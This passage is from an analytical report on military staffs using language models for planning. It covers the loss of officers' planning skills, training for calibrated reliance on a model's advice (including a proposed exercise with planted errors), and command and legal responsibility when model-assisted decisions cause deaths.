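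Adults don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so lost skill doesn't explain the difference between the groups. More likely, the people without GPT-5 had warmed up on the earlier problems, while those with it had mostly read answers. A staff that uses the model for every task would miss that warm-up every day. The effect might add up, but an experiment this short can't show whether it does.

A weaker result from essay writing is still relevant to officers who brief text they didn't write. Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT users often couldn't quote from the essay they had just finished. Zhi and colleagues found a similar gap in memory among people who had a chatbot and plenty of time. Neither study shows that anyone became a worse writer, but an officer who can't remember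 what is in his own annex is poorly prepared to answer the commander, even if he could have written it well himself.

Research on calculators, the longest record of handing mental work to a machine, is more reassuring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two pooled analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. This is what supporters of replacement hope for, since students who spend less time on long division can spend more on problems. But a calculator gives the right answer every time, while a language model makes errors that its user needs to be able to catch.

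Skilled people may also use AI differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those on the rosters of elite contests. The paper suggests that contests without AI select people who use it to practise more over people who use it instead of practising. The study only analysed records, so the causes are uncertain. If the explanation is right, a staff college could find out which students had been practising by examining them without AI, but would learn very little from a portfolio of AI-assisted orders, however impressive.

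### What staff colleges have seen

No controlled study appears to have compared staff officers' own planning skills with and without a language model. Wilcox and Metcalf, in Military Strategy Magazine, call generative AI's effect on human cognition unexplored. They overlook civilian experiments, but their description is fair for military headquarters.

In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) observed that students at the Marine Corps' staff college turned to AI more for work outside their own specialty and little for work within it. This is a sensible way to finish a plan, but it means that officers use the model most where they have most to learn and are least able to check it. A logistics officer who lets a model write the intelligence paragraph keeps his logistics skills but learns little about intelligence, and staff colleges exist partly to teach officers each other's specialties.

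In the mission analysis trial at the Army's staff college, the students working by hand got a total of 70 hours of practice, and the two using agents got 4. Weist and Kepley counted the difference as time saved, which it would be in a division at war. But a school is meant to give students that practice, and Weist and Kepley didn't test what either group had learned.

A practical exercise for intelligence students, described by DVIDS, the US military's media service, shows one set of planning skills replacing another. The students had to pick the enemy's most likely course of action from five. They wrote instruction files, which they called "skills", that had an AI produce collection matrices, threat templates and intelligence estimates. To write the file for a collection matrix, a student must know what the matrix contains and how it links the commander's questions to the units that can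 answer them. The students who wrote the files could therefore be exchanging one skill for another, but next year's students may inherit the files and never learn how a collection matrix works.

Military educators disagree about how worried to be about AI. Woessner (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education*, wants faculty to ensure that AI doesn't replace students' progress in reading, writing and critical thinking. He reports that James Lacey of Marine Corps University replied that military education is not "grade school" and that officers can already read and write when they arrive. Lacey has a point about today's majors, who learned these skills before chatbots, but his reply doesn't cover the officers who will follow them. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, expects that if undergraduates lean heavily on AI, armies may commission officers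 with less developed critical thinking.

A college could test without much trouble how planning with a model affects officers' ability to plan without one. It would randomly assign half of a class to plan with a model for a term and the other half to plan by hand. Everyone would then plan a crossing alone on paper, and graders who don't know which officer was in which group would mark the plans. The college would need about 60 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on programmers, and nearly 800 for an effect as small as the one in the second fractions experiment. The closest thing to such a test today is probably the US Army War College's closed-book oral examination, which students must pass with at least a B in each of three areas, though it tests how well they think and speak about strategy rather than whether they can work out a march table.

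A headquarters is unlikely to notice on its own that its staff officers are losing their planning skills. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a high-stakes workplace where early gains hid a decline in experts' judgment that surfaced only later. Hours saved and orders produced would both keep improving while a staff got worse at planning.

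### Does staff work build a commander's intuition?

Commanders come from the ranks of staff officers, so if staff officers lose planning skill, commanders could lack it years later. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat make this argument using the Prussian military theorist Clausewitz's term coup d'œil, a commander's ability to quickly see what matters in a confused situation. They hold that officers develop this ability through education, experience and repeated independent judgment. If officers defer to a model's recommendation in every planning cycle, they get fewer chances to judge for themselves, and an army may eventually promote commanders who never developed the ability.

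Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's argument is plausible, but it rests on theory. They don't measure whether officers who did more staff work have better intuition than those who did less. Staff work may also be a poor way to develop intuition. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded together that it is reliable only where situations have regular patterns and people get enough practice with prompt feedback to learn them. Firefighters and chess players meet these conditions. Peacetime planners may not, because they learn whether a plan would have worked from an umpire or a senior officer's opinion.

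*The age of the genius general is over*, an article in Engelsberg Ideas, suggests that the British habit of prizing flashes of brilliance in generals may be regressive in an age of AI. That may be true, but staff planning a river crossing would need fuel estimates and bridge timings either way.

Automating staff work need not weaken planning skills, because much of that work never taught officers judgment. The captains on a 101st Airborne Division brigade's staff, writing for the Modern War Institute, found AI most useful for clerical work. Canter warns that too much automation would erode critical thinking, but he also wants agencies to automate much of their staffs' work. An officer who spends three fewer hours on formatting could wargame a plan a second time. Models can also make exercises easier to run. According to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), the Army's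 staff college has used one to play the headquarters above the students' own in a final exercise on large-scale combat, so students could practise with fewer instructors playing parts.

This reply holds only if commanders leave the saved hours to planning and the practice comes with sound feedback. The model that refereed the college's wargame favoured the friendly side at first. An officer who plays ten wargames with a referee biased this way gets more practice than one who plays two, but may wrongly learn that his attacks succeed.

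### Planning without the model

An enemy can jam radios, cut cables and strike the servers that a headquarters depends on. Suppose the division loses its classified network in the twelfth of its 24 hours, after the staff has briefed the southern plan but before it has written the order. The patrol then reports over a short-range radio that the farm road is mud. The staff now has to replan the crossing to the north using pencils and paper maps.

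Staff officers can revise the plan without brilliance or anything like the model's speed. One officer must work out how long the bridge takes to build at the northern site and how fast vehicles can cross it, and another how much fuel will reach the far bank. A third has to find ground where the brigades can wait out of the enemy's sight. The operations officer must judge whether these pieces fit together and put them into a short order that a brigade commander can follow. Rough figures will do if the officer knows which way they are likely to be wrong. The staff don't need to remember the format of an annex, but they do need to know why the first plan was designed as it was, and officers who only skimmed the model's draft may not.

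Not every officer has to be able to work unaided, but a headquarters needs more than one who can for each skill. Suppose a shift needs four skills, and each officer independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to work unaided. With one officer per skill, the chance of covering all four is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. With two, it is 0.96⁴, or 85 percent, which is another reason not to cut staffs too far.

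Brigades and battalions need the ability to plan by hand even more. They are closer to the enemy and more likely to lose their communications links, and their planners are younger, so they include most of the officers who may never have learned to plan that way. Those officers also have the most to gain from a model on an ordinary day, as the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did. An army that wants both the skill and the model's help will have to make lieutenants and captains plan without the model often enough to learn.

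Models that run on a computer inside the command post would keep working if the network connection were cut, and armies will surely field them. These models would still need power, and they would have no information about events after their last update. A headquarters hiding from enemy sensors may also have to switch off equipment.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want armies to keep an analogue fallback, and a 2025 commentary in Defense One calls for stress tests that subject staffs using AI agents to cyber and electromagnetic attacks. Stress-testing the software shows whether the agents keep running, but to learn whether the officers can manage without them, the exercise director has to switch the agents off, preferably without warning, and time how long the staff takes to produce a plan that the engineer finds credible.

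## Training for calibrated reliance

Even an officer who can plan a crossing by hand has to decide which of the model's answers to use when the network is up. Training for calibrated reliance should help officers accept more of the right advice and reject more of the wrong advice. Their overall trust may rise or fall in the process, and neither change shows that the training worked.

A lecture on hallucinations may not teach calibrated reliance. Suppose a model gives an officer 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. He accepts 60 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, so he decides correctly 70 times. Then he attends a lecture warning that models invent facts. The warning doesn't tell him which answers are invented, so he can only become more skeptical of every answer. He now accepts 48 right answers and 15 wrong ones. He catches five more errors but rejects twelve more good answers, and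 decides correctly 63 times. That could still be an improvement if errors do far more harm than rework. But he has become no better at telling good answers from bad.

### A warning on the screen

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three ways of making people more careful with an LLM's advice, using 400 American crowdworkers and a preregistered analysis plan. Each participant answered two logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes good and sometimes bad. One group saw the plain advice, and another saw it with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with uncertain words shaded red or pink, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the answer, which they had to work out themselves.

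The table covers logic questions on which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. The last column is calculated by assuming that people would treat a better model the same way.

| Advice shown | Right advice taken | Wrong advice refused | Correct decisions if advice is right 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 63.8% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 69.5% |
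| Uncertain words shaded | 52% | 62% | 53.0% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% | 58.5% |

Shading the words and leaving out the answer each produced a statistically significant increase in how often people rejected wrong advice. Both also seem to have made people reject more right advice, though those increases could be due to chance. With a good model, either method would probably do more harm than good. Only the reminder improved the balance between good and bad reliance, and the evidence for that is thin (p = 0.04, with two questions per person).

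In the jar task, the reminder acted more like the lecture in the example above. When only near-complete adoption of the advice counted as reliance, the reminder cut reliance on good advice from 47 to 39 percent and on bad advice from 32 to 21 percent. Only the second drop was significant. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, treats this trial as the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The jar results support that reading better than the results from the logic questions do.

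Bo and colleagues also found that, on the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. An officer's feeling that a course has helped him is therefore poor evidence that it has.

### Prompts that force a check

A cognitive forcing function is a step in the software that makes people think before they can go on. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos brought the idea into research on AI advice with *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They found that such steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the versions that worked best. A headquarters would face the same problem, because hurried officers will look for a way around a step they find annoying.

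Writing down one's own answer before seeing the model's is the simplest forcing step and needs no software. Bo and colleagues point out that all their participants did this, so even the group given plain advice had some protection. The step takes time, though, and an officer may stick to his own wrong answer afterwards.

Later results are less encouraging than the early ones. The best prompt in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues asked people to look for a plan's assumptions, but it did significantly better only than the what-if questions. Its advantage over no prompt could be chance. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, the result reversed, and the odds of judging the plan accurately were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as without any prompt. That analysis also found that more open-minded people were less accurate, which is odd enough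 to suggest a coding mistake. The case for asking officers to list assumptions therefore rests more on common sense than on this experiment.

*Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing steps made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. People who see a warning beside every answer stop reading the warnings. A headquarters could limit forced checks to answers that a plan depends on, such as the condition of a farm road.

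### Teaching how models fail

Most courses teach AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how the systems work and where they go wrong. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned by role-playing the training of a language model scored 55.2 on a literacy scale, against 51.4 for a control group. The gain was largest for knowledge of data. The two groups scored almost the same on recognising AI persuasion and its influence.

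A trial in Pakistan suggests that AI training does not fully protect professionals from flawed recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output each diagnosed six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the loss came entirely from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points on each.

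All the doctors had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. It does show that a large effect remained after 20 hours of training, which is more than most staff officers are likely to get.

Wilcox and Metcalf propose that planners break models in training before using them in operations. They want planners to see a model's limits for themselves, and think step-by-step rules and checklists are of little use while the technology changes so fast. An instructor could start with a question the model answers correctly, such as how long 80 tanks need to cross a floating bridge, and make it harder until the model gets it wrong. The instructor could then remove the only report on a road from the model's files and ask whether the road will carry tanks. Some models will answer that they lack the information and others will describe a firm road. An officer who has seen this will know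 to ask what an answer is based on.

Nobody seems to have tested training sessions in which officers try to break a model. The danger is that officers who watch a model fail for an hour will reject its good answers too, as people did in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. The sessions should probably also include tasks the model does well.

Such a session should above all show an officer the model's record on each kind of task. He is unlikely to learn it from use alone, since the students tested by Jones and colleagues became warier of a bad adviser only when they were shown the correct answers. War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, by a test pilot who has supervised autonomous aircraft, proposes a manual that would rate risk by how hard a task is for the machine rather than the human, and express that risk as a probability. The same idea would suit a staff, since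 calculating march times is easy for a major with a table but may be hard for the model, while summarising 200 pages of doctrine is the reverse.

Software can also give users information about a model's reliability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, who saw planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged across three LLMs from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

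This is one of the better results for any intervention, but it overstates how well the traffic light works. The researchers planted the errors, so three other models had a fair chance of spotting them. If no file covers the farm road and all three models assume it is firm, the light will be green even if they are wrong.

### What the forces teach and require

Most official programmes aim mainly to get people using AI, and treat calibrated reliance as a secondary goal or leave it out. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes an Uncle Sam-style Pentagon poster that reads "I want YOU to use AI". Few GenAI.mil users had received any training by May.

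The services are adding courses. *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (Military Times, 2026) reports that an Air Force team of about 100 people was preparing training in May to bring everyone to a baseline of AI literacy. By then, about 500 sailors had taken a Navy orientation class. *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) reports on a RAND study that favours certificates people can accumulate over a career, partly to modernise military education.

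Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains the service's equipment, has gone further in its plans. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reports that the command wants data and AI literacy in every role and will work on certification programmes. Training is the third of four phases, though, and the command must first finish an inventory, which should take about six months, and set up new offices.

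Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Comfort is a doubtful goal, since the doctors who followed planted errors may have been comfortable. The Air Force is already changing its flying publications for autonomous aircraft, but the test pilot writes that existing manuals teach operators little about supervising an agent beyond approving or vetoing pre-programmed actions. A staff officer reviewing a model's plan is in much the same position.

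Kahn and colleagues write that West Point teaches cadets about making decisions with AI, but their comparison can't show that this teaching caused the cadets' caution. At the Marine Corps' staff college, students had an LLM tool for four of five planning exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu concluded that enthusiastic but inexperienced students soon became frustrated, and they recommend structured onboarding, practice scenarios and coaching by a few well-trained colleagues. They also want teams to bring in AI output at set points, such as mission analysis and risk assessment. The college measured use of the tool with surveys and the vendor's data, which can't show whether students accepted the right answers. At the set points, teams could also record which outputs they rejected and why.

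Britain's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires the people concerned to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, but it does not specify how to test this understanding.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, comes closest to asking for such a test. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend that organisations set and maintain qualification standards for users' understanding of a system. They also recommend consistent interfaces, particularly where upgrades are likely, and regular reviews of the organisation's own policies. A unit could apply the first recommendation by having officers qualify on a model, as they do on a weapon, before they use its output in a real order.

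No published trial appears to have randomly assigned officers to a course on LLMs and then measured which advice they accepted.

### Twenty questions about a river

The following exercise would give a staff college such a measure in one morning. It combines methods from the trials above, and nobody seems to have run it in this form.

Each officer gets a folder with the division's order, a map, the intelligence reports and the engineers' tables, plus twenty questions about the river crossing. He first takes about a minute per question to write his own answer. Then he sees the model's answers and has 40 minutes to accept or reject all twenty, giving a one-line reason for each rejection. A proper check takes about four minutes, so he has time to check only about ten answers and must choose which.

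Fourteen of the model's answers are right and six are wrong. Instructors should run the questions on the model that the officers actually use and keep its real mistakes. If there are too few, they can write more of the same kind. The mix might look like this:

| Kind of question | Questions | Wrong | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | 5 | 0 | – |
| Summaries of reports | 5 | 1 | Leaves out the only report of an enemy battery near the southern site |
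| Terrain | 5 | 2 | Calls the farm road firm, though no report covers it; gives the river's depth from before the rain |
| Time and supply | 5 | 3 | Sends every tanker over a one-way bridge twice; gets 200 tanks across in an hour; uses daytime speed for a night march |

Every error needs a clue in the folder so that finding it doesn't depend on luck. For the farm road, the clue is that no report mentions it, and the best answer is "unknown". The registration of the Pakistani trial, *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, likewise called for subtle errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. The wrong answers should match the right ones in length, tone and format, and a few right answers should be clumsy or surprising, so that officers can't score well by judging the prose.

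Instructors shouldn't say how many answers are wrong, because officers would stop looking once they had found six. They should also shuffle the answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. A good advanced version of the exercise would start with a run of correct answers, since a real model may behave that way for weeks.

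An officer who picks his ten checks at random will find three of the six errors on average. If he knows that this model is weak on terrain and arithmetic and spends all ten checks there, he can find five. He would find the sixth, a missing report, by comparing the summary with the folder.

Each officer gets two scores. Suppose a captain and a major finish like this:

| | Captain | Major |
|---|---|---|
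| Wrong advice rejected | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Right advice accepted | 14 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Correct decisions | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The captain and the major have equal totals, and someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 14. But the captain let four errors through, while the major rejected four good answers. If a missed error wastes ten hours of staff time and a needless rejection wastes half an hour, the captain's mistakes would waste 40 hours and the major's two. The captain needs practice in choosing what to check. The major may need to see the model's record on doctrine questions, where he could have accepted every answer and spent the time on something else.

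The major's reasons matter too. If he rejected the farm road because "models make things up", he would have rejected a firm road as well, and the instructor shouldn't credit him with finding the error. The answers officers write before seeing the model's help the instructor interpret the score for accepting good advice. If the captain had already written the model's answer on ten of the fourteen questions it got right, only the other four show that he can recognise good advice.

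The same person can show both patterns. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors overall accepted right advice that contradicted them 64.3 percent of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6 percent of the time. When the advice carried a citation that supported it, they behaved like the captain, accepting 77 percent of the right advice but resisting only 35 percent of the wrong. Without a citation, they behaved like the major, accepting only 34 percent of the right advice but resisting 92 percent of the wrong. An instructor could put sources beside half the answers and see whether an officer's scores change in the same way.

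Six wrong answers are too few to grade an individual officer. An officer who catches half of all errors in the long run still has about a one in three chance of catching two or fewer in this exercise, and the same chance of catching four or more. A class of 30 officers makes 180 decisions about wrong advice, which is enough for a college to judge whether its course works, particularly if half the class takes the exercise before the course and half after.

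Feedback should follow quickly, while officers remember the reasons for their decisions. For each error, the instructor shows the clue in the folder and asks who saw it. The instructor then gives a second set of twenty questions, with no feedback until the end, to test whether officers learned to look for clues or only memorised the answers.

### After the course

Any improvement will probably fade, though there is little evidence on how fast. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study typically finished in under ten minutes, and Ghosh and colleagues' experiment took about an hour, so neither study could measure what people did a month later. Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working, because users learn to ignore it. They suggest varying it or showing it only where errors are common. The effect of a course may also wear off once officers have seen a few hundred good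 answers in a row.

The exercise could also teach the wrong lesson, since three answers in ten were wrong and a good model may do much better. An officer who expects that error rate will waste time checking a model that makes one error in twenty answers, or stop checking entirely when the first forty turn out to be right. Instructors should explain afterwards that they raised the error rate on purpose, and give officers the model's tested error rate for each kind of task.

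An update to the model makes part of the training obsolete, although checking the source of a claim or redoing the arithmetic will still work. The college should rerun the twenty questions on each new version and replace planted errors that the model no longer makes. Officers who took the old exercise can then do a short one with the new answers. If the model now gets night marches right but the captain still rejects every march time because of what the old exercise taught him, his score for accepting correct advice will drop, and he can learn in the classroom that he is rejecting good advice.

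## Command responsibility for decisions made on a model's advice

Even a well-trained captain will sometimes accept wrong advice from a model, and if people die because of it, somebody has to answer for the decision. "Who is responsible?" can mean four things, and the commander may be responsible in one sense while nobody is responsible in another.

A commander is accountable to his superiors for everything his unit does or fails to do, and can lose his post over a mistake he didn't make. He is also liable for his own orders, as anyone is for his own acts. Command responsibility covers only crimes by subordinates that he knew or should have known about and did not prevent or punish. Under state responsibility, the country owes reparation for unlawful acts by its armed forces even if no court convicts anyone.

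| | What triggers it | Must a person be at fault? | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability for the unit | Any failure in the unit | No | Reprimand, loss of command |
| Liability for one's own orders | The commander's own order or plan | Yes, to a degree that depends on the offence | Discipline or trial |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime | Yes, by failing to prevent or punish it | Discipline or trial |
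| State responsibility | A breach of the law by the armed forces | No | Apology, compensation |

### The legal tests

The main treaty on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Because these duties cover those who plan an attack, they apply to staff officers as well as the commander.

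Courts judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him, but the tribunal thought the belief reasonable. The standard does not protect every honest mistake. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the information he had. A commander who has hours to read the reports but reads only a model's summary may fail that test.

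Under Article 86 of the Protocol, a superior may face penal or disciplinary responsibility for a subordinate's breach if he knew of it, or "had information which should have enabled" him to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to stop or punish it. Under Article 87, states must require commanders to teach their troops the law, prevent breaches and report them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes a commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or "should have known" of the crimes, they resulted from his failure to control the forces properly, and he did not take all necessary and reasonable measures.

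The United States has not ratified either treaty and tries its soldiers under its own military code. It is still bound by customary law, which the campaign group Human Rights Watch says includes the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

### Why a model is not a subordinate

Perry proposes judging a model like a junior lieutenant, but the law of command responsibility doesn't make a commander answer for a model as he would for a lieutenant. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to crimes, and a crime requires a person with a guilty state of mind. The ICC tries only natural persons. A commander can prevent a model's errors by switching it off, but he can't teach it its legal duties, discipline it or send it to trial.

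The law treats a model more like a tool than a subordinate, so any action an officer takes based on its output is the officer's own. Suppose an analyst passes on a model's false summary in good faith and the commander approves a strike based on it. If neither committed a crime, there is no subordinate's crime for which the commander could be responsible under Article 28.

Article 86 of the Protocol is wider because it covers any breach and includes disciplinary responsibility. A commander who knowingly allows his analysts to approve summaries without opening the reports could be answerable for their failure to verify targets, even if nobody committed a war crime.

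### What a commander should have known

Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute differ on how much a commander must find out. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges, applying wording close to the Protocol's, held that a superior is liable only if information that put him on notice was available to him. ICC judges, at an early stage of the case against the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, read the Statute's "should have known" as requiring a commander to take active steps to learn what his forces were doing. If courts treated a model's errors similarly, a commander who never asked for the model's test results would be less exposed to liability under the Protocol than under the Statute. No court appears to have ruled on this, and both treaties' wording concerns subordinates, so applying it to software is an extrapolation.

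The hardest case is a model with a known failure rate. Suppose tests show that a model leaves out a decisive fact in 2 of every 100 target summaries. A commander who knows this doesn't thereby know that the building in any single strike is a home. But if he approves 1,000 strikes on such summaries, he should expect about 20 to rest on a flawed one. The chance that none does is below one in 500 million, so he can be practically certain that at least one summary is flawed, though he doesn't know which.

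If knowing the error rate counted as knowledge of each mistaken strike, almost any large air campaign would be criminal, because human analysts make errors too. It seems more workable to treat the rate as notice that someone must check the targets, and then to ask whether checking was feasible. At ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets takes 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts, which a large command could probably provide.

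A specific warning is much stronger evidence that a commander had reason to doubt a model's advice than a failure rate is. If an engineer writes that no report covers a farm road, the commander knows which sentence of the advice to doubt. A court should probably give little weight to a notice on every screen that AI can make mistakes, because it gives him almost no information.

A skipped check matters most when the headquarters normally made that check or had a rule requiring it, had time to do it, and would have found the error by doing it. The ICC appeals judges who acquitted Bemba in 2018 said that a commander need not take every conceivable measure. A staff that checked the twenty summaries its plan depended on, but missed an error in a minor summary it did not check, would have a fair defence.

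### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers argue that a machine's error can leave deaths for which nobody deserves blame. Andreas Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*, writing about machines that learn while in use and so behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict. Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*, considering in turn the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine. For a planning model, the argument would run like this:

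1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if he had knowledge of it and control over it.
2. The commander had neither over the model's error.
3. Nobody else had them either, and a machine can't bear blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the deaths that the error caused.

Sparrow adds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. The argument is still current. The Irish Examiner's *International treaty to curb military use of AI 'urgent and essential'* reports that Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard law lecturer, planned to tell an Irish parliamentary committee that it would be hard to hold operators accountable for the unpredictable actions of a machine they can't understand.

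The premise about blame is too strong. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel neither knows about the crash nor controls the car when it happens, but people still blame him because he chose to drive while tired. A defender can weaken the premise so that blame requires only that the person could have foreseen and avoided the outcome with reasonable care, but then it is much harder to show that the commander escapes blame.

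Unlike the machines Sparrow describes, which choose their own targets, a planning model produces text, and nothing happens until an officer acts on it. The commander can't control which sentence will be wrong, but he decides whether to consult the model, which parts of the plan it may draft, who checks them and whether to sign. He is therefore responsible for choosing to rely on the model.

This reply has force only if he had a real choice. If a superior orders him to use the model, the tempo leaves him a minute for each target, and he cannot see the original reports, then he has the authority to approve but little control. Most of the blame should then fall on whoever set those conditions.

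A commander who used a tested model, had its important claims checked and was still unlucky doesn't deserve blame. This gap in responsibility isn't new, since the same happens when a good engineer makes an honest mistake. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) argue that the crucial moral question is whether the technology distributes risk fairly, not who is responsible. Their answer seems right for true accidents. It is less reassuring if models make careless decisions look like accidents, because a signed approval with a clean summary attached looks the same whether or not anyone read the reports.

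The claim that nobody else had knowledge or control is the easiest to attack. A developer may have hidden a fault, an official may have approved the model without testing it, an analyst may have left a database out of date, and a general may have set an impossible pace. The greater difficulty is that each may have contributed only a little. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

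On 28 February 2026, two US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry attributed the strike to an accumulation of smaller decisions, not a single catastrophic one. Moral blame can be divided among many people, but a criminal conviction requires proof of each defendant's guilty state of mind. The responsibility gap is therefore probably wider in criminal law than in ethics.

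### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that people rarely see a gap in responsibility. *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (James Igoe Walsh, 2015) reports a survey experiment about mission failures and civilian casualties. Participants still held political and military leaders responsible when the weapon was autonomous, and they also blamed its designers and programmers.

People sometimes blame the human more than the machine. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described to participants crashes in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. Participants blamed whichever one made a mistake, but when both did, they put less of the blame on the machine. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who absorbs the blame for a system he only partly controlled.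 An officer who approves a model's plan could easily end up in that position.

Blame may also depend on whether the advice was conventional. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision about a drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably if he had accepted the advice. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not protect him in the same way. If boards of inquiry think similarly, a commander is safest from blame when he accepts a model's plan that looks like doctrine, and officers may already trust such plans too much.

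Decision-makers can also shift blame onto a machine. In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (*Hiding Behind Machines*, 2022) found that people escaped guilt for a harmful decision more easily by delegating it to a machine than to another person. That differs from Walsh's result, perhaps because participants expect a general to answer for everything done under him but don't expect the same of a stranger in a laboratory.

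The cadets in the study by Salatino and colleagues reported feeling less responsible when an AI advised them, but Walsh's participants would presumably have held a commander in the same position fully responsible. An officer could therefore receive more blame than he expects. All four experiments on blame used civilians, not court-martial panels, to judge other people. Lushenko predicts that leaders who lose a war after adopting a machine's recommendations would face consequences ranging from censure to removal, but his survey of officers measured trust and did not test this.

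### Troops lost on an invented road

Suppose the commander at the river approves the plan with the invented farm road, the tanks sink into the mud, and enemy artillery kills 40 of his soldiers.

This is a disaster but not a breach of the laws of war. The enemy may lawfully fire on tanks, and treaties do not forbid a bad plan. The commander has no command responsibility in the legal sense because no subordinate committed a crime. His state owes the enemy nothing, and under a 1950 Supreme Court ruling, the soldiers' families generally can't sue the US government either.

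The commander answers to his own army, which can relieve him even if he was not careless. A charge requires more, though under the US military code negligence is enough for dereliction of duty. Armies seldom prosecute tactical misjudgments, and with good reason, because commanders who feared a trial after every defeat would take too few risks. The engineer may also answer for keeping quiet about a vague doubt, and the operations officer for briefing the road as a fact. The official who approved the model for planning answers for what he knew about its record on terrain.

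Most of the evidence would be ordinary paperwork. Investigators would want to know whether any report in the files covered the road, whether the plan named a source, and which officer signed the estimate. They would also ask why nobody sent a patrol when fifteen hours remained. The commander's position is much better if he asked what supported the claim and the engineer assured him that the road was firm. The model's fluency is a poor excuse for asking nobody, at least when he had time to ask.

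### Civilians killed on a false summary

Now suppose the division plans to destroy a building near the crossing that it believes is an enemy headquarters. A model summarises 200 reports and leaves out the one that says families have moved in. The strike kills 30 civilians and no soldiers. What the commander answers for depends on what the record shows:

| What the record shows | The commander's likely position |
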